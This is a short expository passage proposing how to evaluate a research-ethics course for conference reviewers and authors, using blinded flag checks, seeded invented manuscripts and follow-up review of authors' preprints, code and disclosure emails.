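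If the course passed, the conference could offer it to a random half of its reviewers in the next cycle. Specialists who didn't know which reviewers had taken it would check the flags. This would give a realistic false-flag rate, but it wouldn't show much about missed papers, because a random sample of 500 unflagged submissions would probably contain at most one dangerous paper. To measure detection, the chairs would have to add a few invented manuscripts.

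The trial could measure authors' conduct more directly than most studies of ethics teaching. Six months after the course, researchers who didn't know who had taken it could check the authors' preprints and public code for operational detail. They could also ask for dated emails showing when each team told the affected company. This evidence would show whether training had changed what authors did, regardless of their answers to a questionnaire.
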